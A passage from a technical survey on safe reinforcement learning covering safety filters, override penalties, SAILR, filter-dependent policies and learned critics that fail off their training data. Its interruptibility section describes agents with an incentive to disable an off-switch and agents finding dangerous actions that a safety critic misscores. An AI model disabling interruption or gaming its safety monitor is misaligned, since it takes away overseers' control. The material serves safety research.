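In the earlier example of a linearized safety layer, with sensitivities g = (0.2, 0.1), the layer corrected the proposal (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.1). It also corrects (0.6, 0.3) and (2, 1) to (0.2, 0.1), because all three proposals lie on a line through that point in the direction of g. Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping of different proposals to the same action "action aliasing".

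In the environment view, an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value. Its gradient along the line is therefore zero and doesn't move the policy back toward the safe set. A less accurate critic may have a nonzero gradient there, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that its errors can help by keeping the policy moving.

In the policy view, the critic scores only the executed action, so it can have a useful slope there. The problem is in the correction. As long as the limit stays active, a small change in the proposal changes the executed action according to the matrix

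I − g gᵀ / (g · g)

Here I is the identity matrix, and g gᵀ is the table of products of g's components. With g = (0.2, 0.1), the products are 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and g · g is 0.05. The matrix is therefore

| | First component of the proposal | Second component of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First component of the executed action | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Second component of the executed action | −0.4 | 0.8 |

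Suppose the critic's slope at the executed action is (−2, −1), so the return would rise if the agent moved further inside the safe set. Multiplying by the matrix gives (−0.4 + 0.4, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0, 0), so the policy receives no signal. With a slope of (−3, −1), it receives (−0.2, 0.4), only the part of the slope that runs along the limit.

Gros and colleagues derived this correction for deterministic policies, with an additional curvature term for curved limits. They showed that omitting the correction biases the gradient. The zero in the example is correct because moving the proposal slightly from (1, 0.5) toward (0.2, 0.1) changes neither the executed action nor the return. Only moving it past (0.2, 0.1) would improve the return, and a gradient does not capture the effect of a move that large. At a corner where two independent limits are active, the matrix for a two-component action is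 zero, so the policy receives no gradient signal in any direction.

### Projecting the best action is not always best

Gros and colleagues found that, in Q-learning, learning the best unrestricted action and then projecting it onto the safe set can give a worse result than looking for the best action within the set.

Suppose the value of an action (x, y) is 10 − (x − 1)² − ¼(y − 0.5)², so an error in x lowers the value four times as much as an equal error in y. The best unrestricted action is (1, 0.5). Projecting it to satisfy the same safety limit gives (0.2, 0.1), which has a value of 9.32, but the best action that satisfies the limit is (0.5, −0.5), which has a value of 9.5. The projection misses this action because it minimizes distance without accounting for how much each component affects the value.

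The values of unsafe actions are also unreliable, because the agent never executes them. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing Q over only the safe actions, both when choosing an action and when computing the training target. With a handful of discrete actions, this only requires skipping the rejected ones. With continuous actions, the agent has to solve a constrained optimization problem at each step, which can be difficult when a neural network represents Q.

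### How a penalty restores the signal

A common penalty is w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, where w is a weight the designer chooses. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8 for the proposal (1, 0.5) and 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2 for (0.6, 0.3). The two proposals still have the same result, but the penalty now trains the policy toward the one closer to the safe set. At (1, 0.5), the penalty falls fastest in the direction (−1.6, −0.8), the direction in which the projection had removed the signal.

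A fixed penalty for every override would not distinguish between these two proposals. Markgraf and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Markgraf and Althoff (2023) found that agents with a proportional penalty often outperformed agents with a fixed penalty or none. They add that *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) confirmed this with a physical quadrotor.

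In the environment view, the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the critic also learns about later penalties that an action will lead to. The policy can then learn to stay well inside the safe set if this avoids future overrides. In principle, the penalty doesn't rule out the best safe policy, which can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions itself. But a policy that adds random noise to an action at the safety limit will often exceed the limit, so the penalty can push the policy further inside the safe set than the task requires.

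Subtracting the penalty from the reward does not solve the problem in the policy view, because the gradient still passes through the projection. The penalty has to apply directly to the proposal. One option is to add the squared distance between the proposed action and its projection to the policy's training loss. This pulls unsafe proposals toward the boundary of the safe set but no further, since the distance is zero everywhere inside the set. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties from the proposed action. Its gradient does not pass through the projection and can move the policy's proposals into the interior of the safe set.

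### Comparing the two views in experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested both views with TD3, an off-policy successor to DDPG that learns a deterministic policy, and A2C, an on-policy algorithm that learns a randomized one. The four simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply while keeping it near a set temperature. They ran each method seven times.

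With A2C, the two views gave identical results, as the theory predicts. A2C learns a value for each state and evaluates an action from the reward and the next state, neither of which depends on which action the algorithm records. The policy update uses the probability of the proposed action in both cases. Penalizing overrides improved performance considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly on heating. It slightly worsened performance on the obstacle task, because the best route runs close to the obstacles and avoiding overrides conflicts with taking it.

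With TD3 and no penalty, the environment view was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy view was slightly better. Several runs in the policy view did not converge. Both remedies improved the policy view's performance on all four tasks. The second critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating tasks, and the simple distance loss worked better on the obstacle task, where the best action usually lies on the limit.

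On each task, at least one of the two improved policy versions matched or beat the environment view with a penalty. This comparison somewhat favours the policy view, because Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty weights for each method and reported the best. The policy view's best result on each task was therefore chosen from eight settings, and the environment view's from four. The policy view also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because each update differentiates through an optimization problem. For most designers, the environment view with a proportional penalty is the better starting point, although its weight needs tuning, since large weights significantly reduced the return on the pendulum.

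### Ending the episode at the first override

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that treats an override as a failure of the task policy. When the filter rejects a proposed action, a backup policy takes over, but the task policy's training record ends with the proposed action and a penalty, as if the agent had entered a state it could never leave and where it would receive no further reward. The designer can then use an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, with no separate constraint.

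This discourages the agent from triggering overrides without needing a large penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 1. An agent that triggers an override loses 1 and all its future reward, whereas an agent that chooses a permitted action avoids the penalty and can keep collecting reward. The best policy for this modified task therefore never triggers an override, provided that every state with a rejected action also has a permitted one.

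Without that condition, the agent may accept the penalty. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the filter rejects everything, and the only alternative earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 on the next step, the first action is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the agent takes it. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the penalty needed grows with the delay between the reward and the override. If the override came 100 steps after the reward, the penalty would have to exceed 2.7.

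### A trigger relative to the backup policy

SAILR's filter guarantees a permitted action by comparing risks. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. The filter rejects a proposal if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup action) > η

where η is a threshold of zero or more. This difference is called an advantage, here measured in risk. The action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup's own action, so the filter always permits it.

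Suppose the backup's action carries a risk of 0.30 and the proposal 0.32. With η = 0.05, SAILR allows the proposal, whereas a filter with a fixed risk threshold of 0.1 would reject both actions. If the backup's risk is 0 and the proposal's is 0.08, SAILR rejects the proposal and the fixed threshold allows it. Wagener and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are too conservative in states where the backup doesn't help, and that the agent should be free to explore there.

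That freedom can be harmful when some failures are worse than others. Once the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it will crash whatever it does. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, accelerating for one step before braking raises the estimated risk by only about 0.01, so a filter with η = 0.08 would let the car keep accelerating and hit the wall at about 11.8 m/s. Full braking would have reduced the impact speed to 4.5 m/s, but a yes-or-no violation label is the same for both crashes.

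### SAILR's guarantees

If the risk estimates are exact and η is zero, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup policy from the starting states. The backup needs to be safe only from the states where episodes begin. The proof adds up the extra risk of each executed action compared with the backup's action. If no action adds risk, the filtered policy's total risk cannot exceed the backup's.

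With a positive threshold η, the total risk can grow by up to (η + σ)/(1 − γ), where σ measures how far the risk estimate falls short of a cautious one. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times η + σ. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.08 with a neural network in one task, which gives a bound of at least 8 on a probability that cannot exceed 1. For the bound to limit the added risk to one percentage point, η + σ would have to be at most 0.0001.

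A second guarantee limits the risk of running the task policy without the filter. This risk exceeds the filtered policy's by at most ε divided by the size of the penalty, where ε is how far the task policy falls short of the best return in the modified task. With a penalty of 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 could therefore add up to 0.5 to the risk. The learned policy may also get a lower return than the best safe policy if the best safe policy would have triggered overrides.

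### Results on two simulated robots

In the first task, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop. In the second task, a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with constrained policy optimization and two Lagrangian methods, one of which also filtered actions with a conservative critic.

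On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR achieved higher returns than the other methods, were safer after training and had fewer violations during training. On the runner, SAILR reduced training violations by orders of magnitude and achieved a return comparable to that of constrained policy optimization. However, SAILR had more information than the other methods, because it started with a backup policy and estimated risk with a dynamics model or, in one version, a network trained on 10 million state-action pairs.

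The experiments with the runner also showed why every state needs a permitted action. A simple filter that predicted the link's height one step ahead prevented all violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues attribute this to states in which the filter rejected every action. A filter that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that remained safe without it. With either filter, a larger penalty made the final policy safer but lowered its return.

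The risk estimates in these experiments used a cost that rose gradually near the forbidden region. When Wagener and colleagues replaced it with a yes-or-no cost on the point robot, only the version with an accurate dynamics model still achieved a high return while training safely. When the model used half the robot's true mass, violations increased and learning became unstable. The same inaccurate model caused far fewer violations with the gradual cost.

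### Matching the record to the algorithm

For PPO, A2C and other on-policy algorithms, the training record should contain the proposed action and its probability, with the reward and next state that followed the executed action. When the override is a small correction, it is reasonable to add a penalty proportional to the distance between the two actions. That distance is less informative if a backup policy takes over completely, and ending the record at the override, as SAILR does, gives a clearer signal. The task policy then learns nothing from the steps after the override, so ending the record works poorly if early policies trigger an override soon after every episode starts.

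For soft actor-critic, TD3 and similar off-policy algorithms, the simplest choice is again to store the proposed action and apply a proportional penalty. Storing the executed action in the same record is also useful, because the safety critic and any dynamics model need it. If the filter is still learning, old proposals may no longer lead to the recorded results, so the designer should favour recent data or use the policy view, whose records stay valid. The policy view requires a correction that the training software can differentiate, and usually an extra loss on the proposal. For Q-learning with a few discrete actions, the agent can store the executed action and exclude rejected actions from both its choices and its targets, so no penalty is needed.

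## How policies behave with the safety mechanism on and off

A policy trained behind a safety filter is never trained on the outcomes of the actions the filter blocks. If the filter brakes whenever the policy proposes accelerating toward a wall, the policy may keep proposing it for as long as the filter works. Running the trained policy with the filter on and then off shows how much it depends on the filter.

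### Removing the filter after training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, ran this comparison on a simulated quadrotor. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds and earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to the policy's action that left the drone a safe route to a region where a simple controller could hold it. Policies trained with the filter were also penalized in proportion to the squared size of each correction.

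| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with a weight of 1 performed best with the filter on but was nearly useless without it. A drone that flew about a metre from the path throughout would earn 31 points, and one that stayed within about 28 cm would earn 214. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied much more without it. The return does not count violations. Every policy broke the limits when the filter was off, though policies trained with a larger penalty did so less often.

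*CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in more than 1,000 random test environments. A policy trained with only a filter did well while the filter was active and much worse without it. A policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in its reward could still reach the goal with the filter off.

A policy that depends on its safety filter may still have learned its training task perfectly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a filter blocks only the actions that make safety impossible to guarantee, the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much as the best policy that never violates the constraint. The result holds only if the policy runs through the same filter after training, and even an optimal policy may still propose actions that the filter blocks. In the paper's tests on a simulated car,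 one filter accepted an action only if its fallback policy could still stop the car. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered soft actor-critic. *FAITH* (2026) likewise puts no safety term in the task reward and deploys the policy together with its filter.

### Adding a filter the policy has never met

Adding a safety filter to a policy trained without one also lowers performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots for a game in which a robot tries to cross a line past its opponent. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. In the symmetric version both robots attack, and in the asymmetric version one attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues trained some policies without a filter and then added one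 for the matches. The table gives the percentage of games won and of games without a violation.

| Policy | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes end at a violation | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| The same, filter added for matches | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| The same, filter added for matches | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |
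| Filter in training and in matches | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

Wu and colleagues' claim that the added filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points is true only of the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, the win rate of the policy in the first row fell by 22 percentage points, and the policy became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

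### Rarer corrections during training

An observation by Dalal and colleagues seems to conflict with the idea that policies come to depend on a safety layer. They made a video of a spaceship learning to fly down a corridor with their safety layer, colouring the ship a stronger red when the correction was larger. The red appeared less often as training went on, which they take as evidence that the agent gradually learned to avoid the walls itself. The video covers several episodes of a single task, and the paper doesn't report counts of corrections or a test with the layer off.

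Both findings can be true, because corrections are counted only in the states that the protected agent visits. If a trained policy needs a correction on 1% of its steps, it has only about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁰) of running for 250 steps without the layer and never needing one. The first uncorrected mistake can also take it into states it never saw in training, where its next actions may be worse.

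The task also affects how much a policy learns from being corrected. The spaceship was rewarded only for reaching the target, and discounting reduced the value of arriving late, so training discouraged flying at walls even without a penalty. On the drone task, the path left the permitted region, so a policy could earn a high return by aiming outside the region while the filter held the drone at the edge.

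### Chattering and stalling

When a policy repeatedly steers toward a limit and the filter keeps correcting it, the machine can oscillate, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how fast the drone's motor commands changed. With the filter on, the average was 16.4 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, 7.5 for the one trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1, and 3.0 for the one trained with the filter and a weight of 100. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty of 1 for each violation was almost as smooth, at 3.2.

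They found a smaller reduction on a real quadrotor, from 237 to 200 with a weight of 1, while the return rose from 264 to 316 out of a possible 375. Training with the violation penalty and no filter again did well, with a rate of 144 and a return of 312, so smoother flight doesn't require training with the filter. However, during training in simulation, before the real flights, the drone broke the limits on 14.3% of steps with the violation penalty alone, compared with 6.3% with the filter and a weight of 1.

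A filter can also stop a robot before it reaches its target. Suppose the target lies directly behind a wall, and the task policy proposes moving straight toward it at velocity (1, 0). The closest velocity that doesn't bring the robot nearer the wall is (0, 0), so the robot stops. If something nudges it sideways, the next proposal points back toward the target, and the robot slides along the wall to the same spot. If the obstacle is round instead, the corrected motion after a nudge carries the robot further around it.

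Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, call such resting points undesired equilibria. They warn that filters can also create repeating loops and trajectories that grow without bound, even when the original controller is stable. They address this by tuning the controller and the filter together in simulation. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed some of the stable resting points while keeping the system safe. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers.

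### Learning to recover without getting stuck

Wang and colleagues observed the same conflict between a learned task policy and a learned recovery policy in a simulated robot that had to reach targets among pillars. They trained the critic on random behaviour, then the recovery policy on the critic's scores, and finally the task policy. While the task policy was training, the recovery policy took over whenever the critic scored the task policy's proposed action above a threshold, as in Recovery RL.

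When a pillar stood between the robot and its target, the task policy drove the robot toward the pillar and the recovery policy drove it away. The robot moved back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone, sometimes even after training had converged. Wang and colleagues call this the adversarial phenomenon. When the robot was between the pillar and the target, both policies drove it in the same direction and learning was faster.

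Their remedy is an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy where risk is high:

b = α · f(Q(s, a)) · (a · a_rec)

Here α sets the size of the bonus, f rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the critic's score increases, and the last factor is the dot product of the proposed action and the recovery action. Suppose α = 1, f = 0.9 and the recovery action is (−1, 0). Proposing (1, 0) then lowers the total reward by 0.9, and proposing (−1, 0) raises it by 0.9. Far from the pillars, f is close to zero, so the task reward largely determines which action is best. They prove that with a very large α, the best action for the next step alone is the recovery action when risk is high and the task's best action otherwise. Over many steps, the bonus could in principle reward an agent for staying in a risky place while agreeing with the recovery policy.

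The trained task policies were tested with the recovery policy switched off. Cost is the number of steps per 1,000 spent in forbidden areas, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows use different forms of f.

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and extra reward, sigmoid f | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Recovery policy and extra reward, Gaussian f | 22.6 | 5.8 |

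Training with the recovery policy halved the violations even after the recovery policy was removed. The lightly penalized drone policies showed the opposite effect. A likely reason is that a takeover sends the robot away from its target, which reduces its reward, whereas the drone's filter changed each action as little as possible.

The extra reward helped less when the recovery policy was active, raising the ratio of average reward to average cost during training only from 2.56 to about 2.67. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the robot got stuck with or without the extra reward, so the evidence that it stops the back-and-forth motion is indirect. They found that the extra reward without the recovery policy was better than no protection, but they conclude that overrides are still necessary during training.

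They also found that a critic trained on random behaviour led to more reward and fewer violations than using the distance to the nearest pillar as the critic, which in turn did better than a critic of the recovery policy. They attribute their critic's advantage over distance to its scoring the proposed action as well as the position.

### Overrides that lead into unfamiliar states

A safety filter's correct override can still cause the task to fail if it moves the machine somewhere the policy has never been. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied this in diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. The demonstrations rarely include a filter pushing the arm aside. After such a push, the camera shows a scene unlike the training data, and the policy may not recover.

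The path-consistent filter changes only the arm's speed. It computes a smooth trajectory through the policy's next few actions and continually checks whether the arm can continue briefly and then stop before a person could reach it. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the planned path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

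In one test, a real arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the path-consistent filter and in 43% with a control barrier function that steered it away from the person. Without a filter it succeeded in 77%, but it was in an unsafe state 67% of the time. Across all tests on the real arm, which also included feeding and taking blocks from a hand, average success was 79% without a filter and 80% with the path-consistent filter. With that filter, the arm never violated a safety constraint.

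Braking on the path works because people move away. If a fixed object blocked the path, the arm would wait indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such objects to future work.

### Interruptions the agent should not learn from

When a person interrupts an agent for reasons outside its task, the designer may want the agent to learn nothing from the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. The robot may then learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

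Suppose a robot earns 1 for carrying outside and 0.6 for sorting inside. It rains half the time, and when it rains the robot is shut down outside and earns nothing. Q-learning values going outside at 1 (ignoring the discount), because it uses the value of the best action available there, which is carrying. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is shutting down, so going outside is worth 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot stays inside.

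Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the limit, it learns the behavior that would be best without interruptions, even though it is interrupted. They prove that Q-learning with a value table has this property. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but a modified version does because its target uses the action the uninterrupted policy would have chosen.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If a person interrupted every trip, the robot would never learn the reward for carrying. The probability of an interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. For example, on the nth visit to a state, the agent could explore and the interruption could fail, each with probability 1/√n. Uninterrupted exploration then has probability 1/n, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, it happens infinitely often. If both probabilities fell as 1/n, the expected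 number of visits with uninterrupted exploration would be only about 1.6. The agent must also be able to return to every state, which rules out permanent damage.

Q-learning ignores interruptions only if it stores the executed action. If it stores the proposed action, half the records of carrying end in a shutdown, and going outside is again worth 0.5. This indifference to interruptions is useful for an off-switch, but it also helps explain why a policy depends on a safety filter, since a Q-learner that stores only executed actions gets no evidence against accelerating toward the wall.

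### The off-switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an off-switch test in which the agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point per step. On one square, it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. Pressing it takes a few extra steps but raises the expected reward by nearly 25 points, so an agent that learns from its interruptions has a strong incentive to press it. Q-learning on executed actions doesn't create this incentive, because it estimates the square's value as if the agent could always walk on.

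In the whisky test, a flask on the way to the goal gives 5 points, but drinking it makes the agent choose 90% of its later actions at random. A deep Q-learning agent drank the whisky because its learning target is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. The same agent with Sarsa's update learned to avoid it. The assumption of perfect later actions, which makes Q-learning indifferent to the off-switch, also makes it fail to account for a real loss of control.

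### What a penalty for overrides teaches

Penalizing the proposed action when it is overridden gives the agent a reason to avoid overrides, and a penalty weight of 10 largely ended the drone policy's dependence on them. The same penalty would defeat safe interruptibility. If the warehouse robot lost 1 point for each interruption, the expected value of going outside would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the robot would gain even more than before by disabling the switch.

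The penalty depends only on whether the mechanism intervened. With a risk threshold of 0.1, an action with a true risk of 0.4 that the critic scores at 0.05 incurs no penalty, while a harmless action scored at 0.15 incurs one. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty by acting safely or by finding dangerous actions that the critic scores as safe, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed. Fewer overrides during training could result from either, so the designer also has to count violations independently of the critic.

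## How a critic fails far from its training data

A learned critic can make two kinds of error. It can miss a danger by scoring a harmful action as acceptable, like those the Road Runner agent found in its corner of the screen, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a harmless action. False alarms waste time or keep the robot from finishing its task, whereas a missed danger can lead to the violation the critic was meant to prevent. A correct alarm can also keep the robot from finishing, for example if the replacement action leaves its gripper in a position from which it can't continue.

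### Actions outside the data

A neural network gives a score for any state and action, however unlike its training data, and the score doesn't show whether it is an extrapolation. Suppose the car's critic has trained only on speeds up to 8 m/s and has learned that the car needs 2 m to stop from 4 m/s and 8 m to stop from 8 m/s. If it extrapolates in a straight line, it will predict a stopping distance of 14 m from 12 m/s, but the true distance is 18 m. It would let the car coast at 12 m/s until it was 14 m from the wall, and even with full braking from there, the car would hit the wall at about 5.7 m/s.

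SQRL's guarantee assumes that pretraining leaves no such gaps, but a new task's reward draws the agent to places it had no reason to visit before. Some changes do not break the critic, though. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked when they increased the friction of the robot's feet during fine-tuning in one variant of the quadruped task.

### Errors copied backward

A critic can learn the wrong scores from a log even if every step in it is accurate. The training target for each step includes the critic's own score for the next action the policy would choose, and the log may contain no example of that action.

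Suppose the car passes through three states in a row. In the log, it coasts in the first two and brakes in the third. The current policy would also coast twice, but then accelerate into the wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, accelerating in the third state has a true score of 0.9. The critic has no data on that action and estimates its score as 0.1.

1. The target for coasting in the second state is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The correct value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
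2. The target for coasting in the first state is then 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The correct value is 0.729.

With a risk threshold of 0.1, the critic now accepts both coasting actions, although the policy is certain to crash. Training longer on the same log would not help, because the log has no data on what happens when the car accelerates in the third state.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for a cost critic than for a reward critic. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly. If two actions are worth 9 and 7 and the critic estimates 5 and 3, the agent still picks the better one. If the same numbers are costs and the limit is 6, the critic accepts both actions even though their true costs exceed the limit.

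Gao and colleagues tested whether critics underestimate cost in two constrained learning algorithms, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method. During training, they compared the critics' estimates with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in several environments. Constrained policy optimization learns from its own recent behaviour, so old logs cannot be the only cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation to both optimizing the policy for low predicted costs and bootstrapping, which spreads the errors, but their measurement does not separate the two effects.

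### Searching for an action that passes

When a filter rejects a proposed action, it may search for a replacement that the critic accepts. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action passes only if the critic underestimates its risk by at least 0.2, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. But if the filter checks 100 actions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The lowest of the 100 scores averages about 0.05, half the threshold, even though that action is as dangerous as the others.

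The same search makes false alarms less harmful. If every action had a true risk of 0.05, the critic would reject a single proposal about 31% of the time, but it would almost never reject all 100 proposals. With a large search, the critic's errors therefore cause harm mainly when it underestimates risk.

In practice, a network gives similar scores to similar actions, so the errors are not independent. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the bag of Skittles scores 7,600 candidate actions at every step, but these lie along 19 lines in action space, with 400 on each line. If all the candidates on a line shared one error, the chance in the example that at least one candidate passed would fall to about 35%.

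Fast critics make large searches practical. One critic scores all 7,600 candidate actions directly in about 10 ms. Using a world model to predict the next state for each candidate instead took 115 ms for 30 candidates, and 50 exceeded the computer's memory. Direct scoring saves time and memory, but it depends on the critic being accurate about actions that may be rare in its training data.

### When the filter prevents the failures it needs

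A critic learns from failures, but a good filter makes them rare. Suppose an unprotected agent fails in 20% of episodes and the filter prevents 95% of these failures. 1,000 episodes then provide 10 failures to train on instead of 200, and collecting 200 would take 20,000 episodes.

Many of the remaining failures provide useful training data because they result from dangers the critic missed. Learning during the task therefore tends to correct these errors, though the agent commits violations in the process. False alarms are harder to correct and can persist, because the agent never executes a blocked action and so cannot discover that the action was harmless.

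A critic that keeps training mostly on recent, safe behaviour may also forget earlier failures, much as a Q-network does, and miss the same dangers again. SQRL's small buffer of recent episodes eventually loses those failures. The memory used by Gao and colleagues covers only the previous round of training, so it would be empty after a round without unsafe states.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block task, pretraining the critic and the recovery policy mattered much more than updating them during the task. This could be because filtered experience taught the critic little, or because the pretraining data already covered the task.

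### Trained on one policy, used on another

A critic trained on a large dataset can still fail if the data come from the wrong policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes this problem for margin critics trained only on the fallback policy's imagined rollouts. In the example of the bag of Skittles, the fallback policy might never grasp the bag, so the critic would have almost no data on lifting or dragging it, which are the actions a task policy proposes.

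A filter that switches completely to the fallback policy only needs an accurate score for the proposed action. The gradual filter picks the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, so errors in the critic's scores affect both when it intervenes and which action it executes.

Nakamura and colleagues' remedy limits each rollout to eight steps, because the world model becomes less reliable over longer ones. In half of the rollouts, the fallback policy chooses every action. In the others, the task policy plans 16 actions from the starting image and the algorithm carries out the first eight. The critic's target uses the next action from whichever policy produced the rollout.

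The mixed data also changes what the critic predicts. Suppose an action leads to a state where the margin is 0.5. From there, the fallback policy could keep the margin at 0.4 or above, but the task policy's next action would score −0.1. Ignoring the discount, the target is 0.4 if the fallback policy acts next and −0.1 if the task policy does. The critic may therefore learn to reject actions that the fallback policy could still have recovered from. The method also assumes that the task policy is fixed while the critic trains. If the task policy is still learning, its actions will drift away from the critic's data again.

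To test mixed training data on hardware, Nakamura and colleagues started a Franka arm with its gripper on the closed end of an open bag of Skittles and had it follow a fixed diagonal path upward. Without a filter, the arm always spilled the Skittles. The switching filter barely let the arm move. The gradual filter trained on mixed data blocked the upward motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. A gradual filter trained without the task policy's data produced erratic movements and spilled in 20% of trials. The paper plots only ten paths per method, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

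Their other remedy was the training penalty that smooths the yes-or-no margin. They prove that the slope of the value function is at most the slope of the margin multiplied by the larger of 1 and

(1 − γ) / (1 − γL)

where L measures how quickly the dynamics can drive two nearby states apart, and γL must be below 1. This is an upper limit, so it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value function, but not that it is necessary. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for learned latent states, and that the limit may be weak when the robot makes contact with objects.

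In a simulated test with two obstacles, a car with no safety filter avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs. With the smoothed margin, both the switching filter and the gradual filter prevented every collision, and the gradual filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's. Without smoothing, both filters kept the car safe in 97 runs, and the gradual filter's corrections were 13% smaller.

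When a task policy controlled the real arm, the gradual filter's advantage depended on the starting position. Each row of the table covers 20 trials per method.

| Task policy's behaviour from the starting position | Spills without a filter | Stalls with the switching filter | Stalls with the gradual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently unsafe | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Consistently safe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
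| Varied | 85% | 95% | 60% |

Neither filter allowed a spill, so all the remaining failures were unfinished tasks. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that from the third position, the gradual filter sometimes pushed the task policy into situations unlike its demonstrations, where it could not finish the lift. Both filters used the same critic, trained on mixed data, so the gradual filter's improvement over the switching filter does not measure the benefit of mixing.

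### A world model that is confidently wrong

A critic can also fail because the states it scores are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The world model kept predicting the old speed, so the critic, which had learned inside that model, overestimated how much room the car had to steer around an obstacle, and the car crashed.

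Two existing warning signals also failed to prevent the crash. One measures disagreement among an ensemble of predictive models. The models had all learned the old speed, so they disagreed no more inside the slippery region than outside it. The other compares the critic's score with its own training target. Both numbers came from the same wrong model, so they could match and still be wrong about the real car.

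Cao and Bansal tested safety filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its images. The filter based on ensemble disagreement had the fewest failures under these conditions, but it often flagged the situation as unfamiliar and left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal count stalled runs separately as incompletions, because a stalled arm can continue later, whereas toppling the vase is irreversible.

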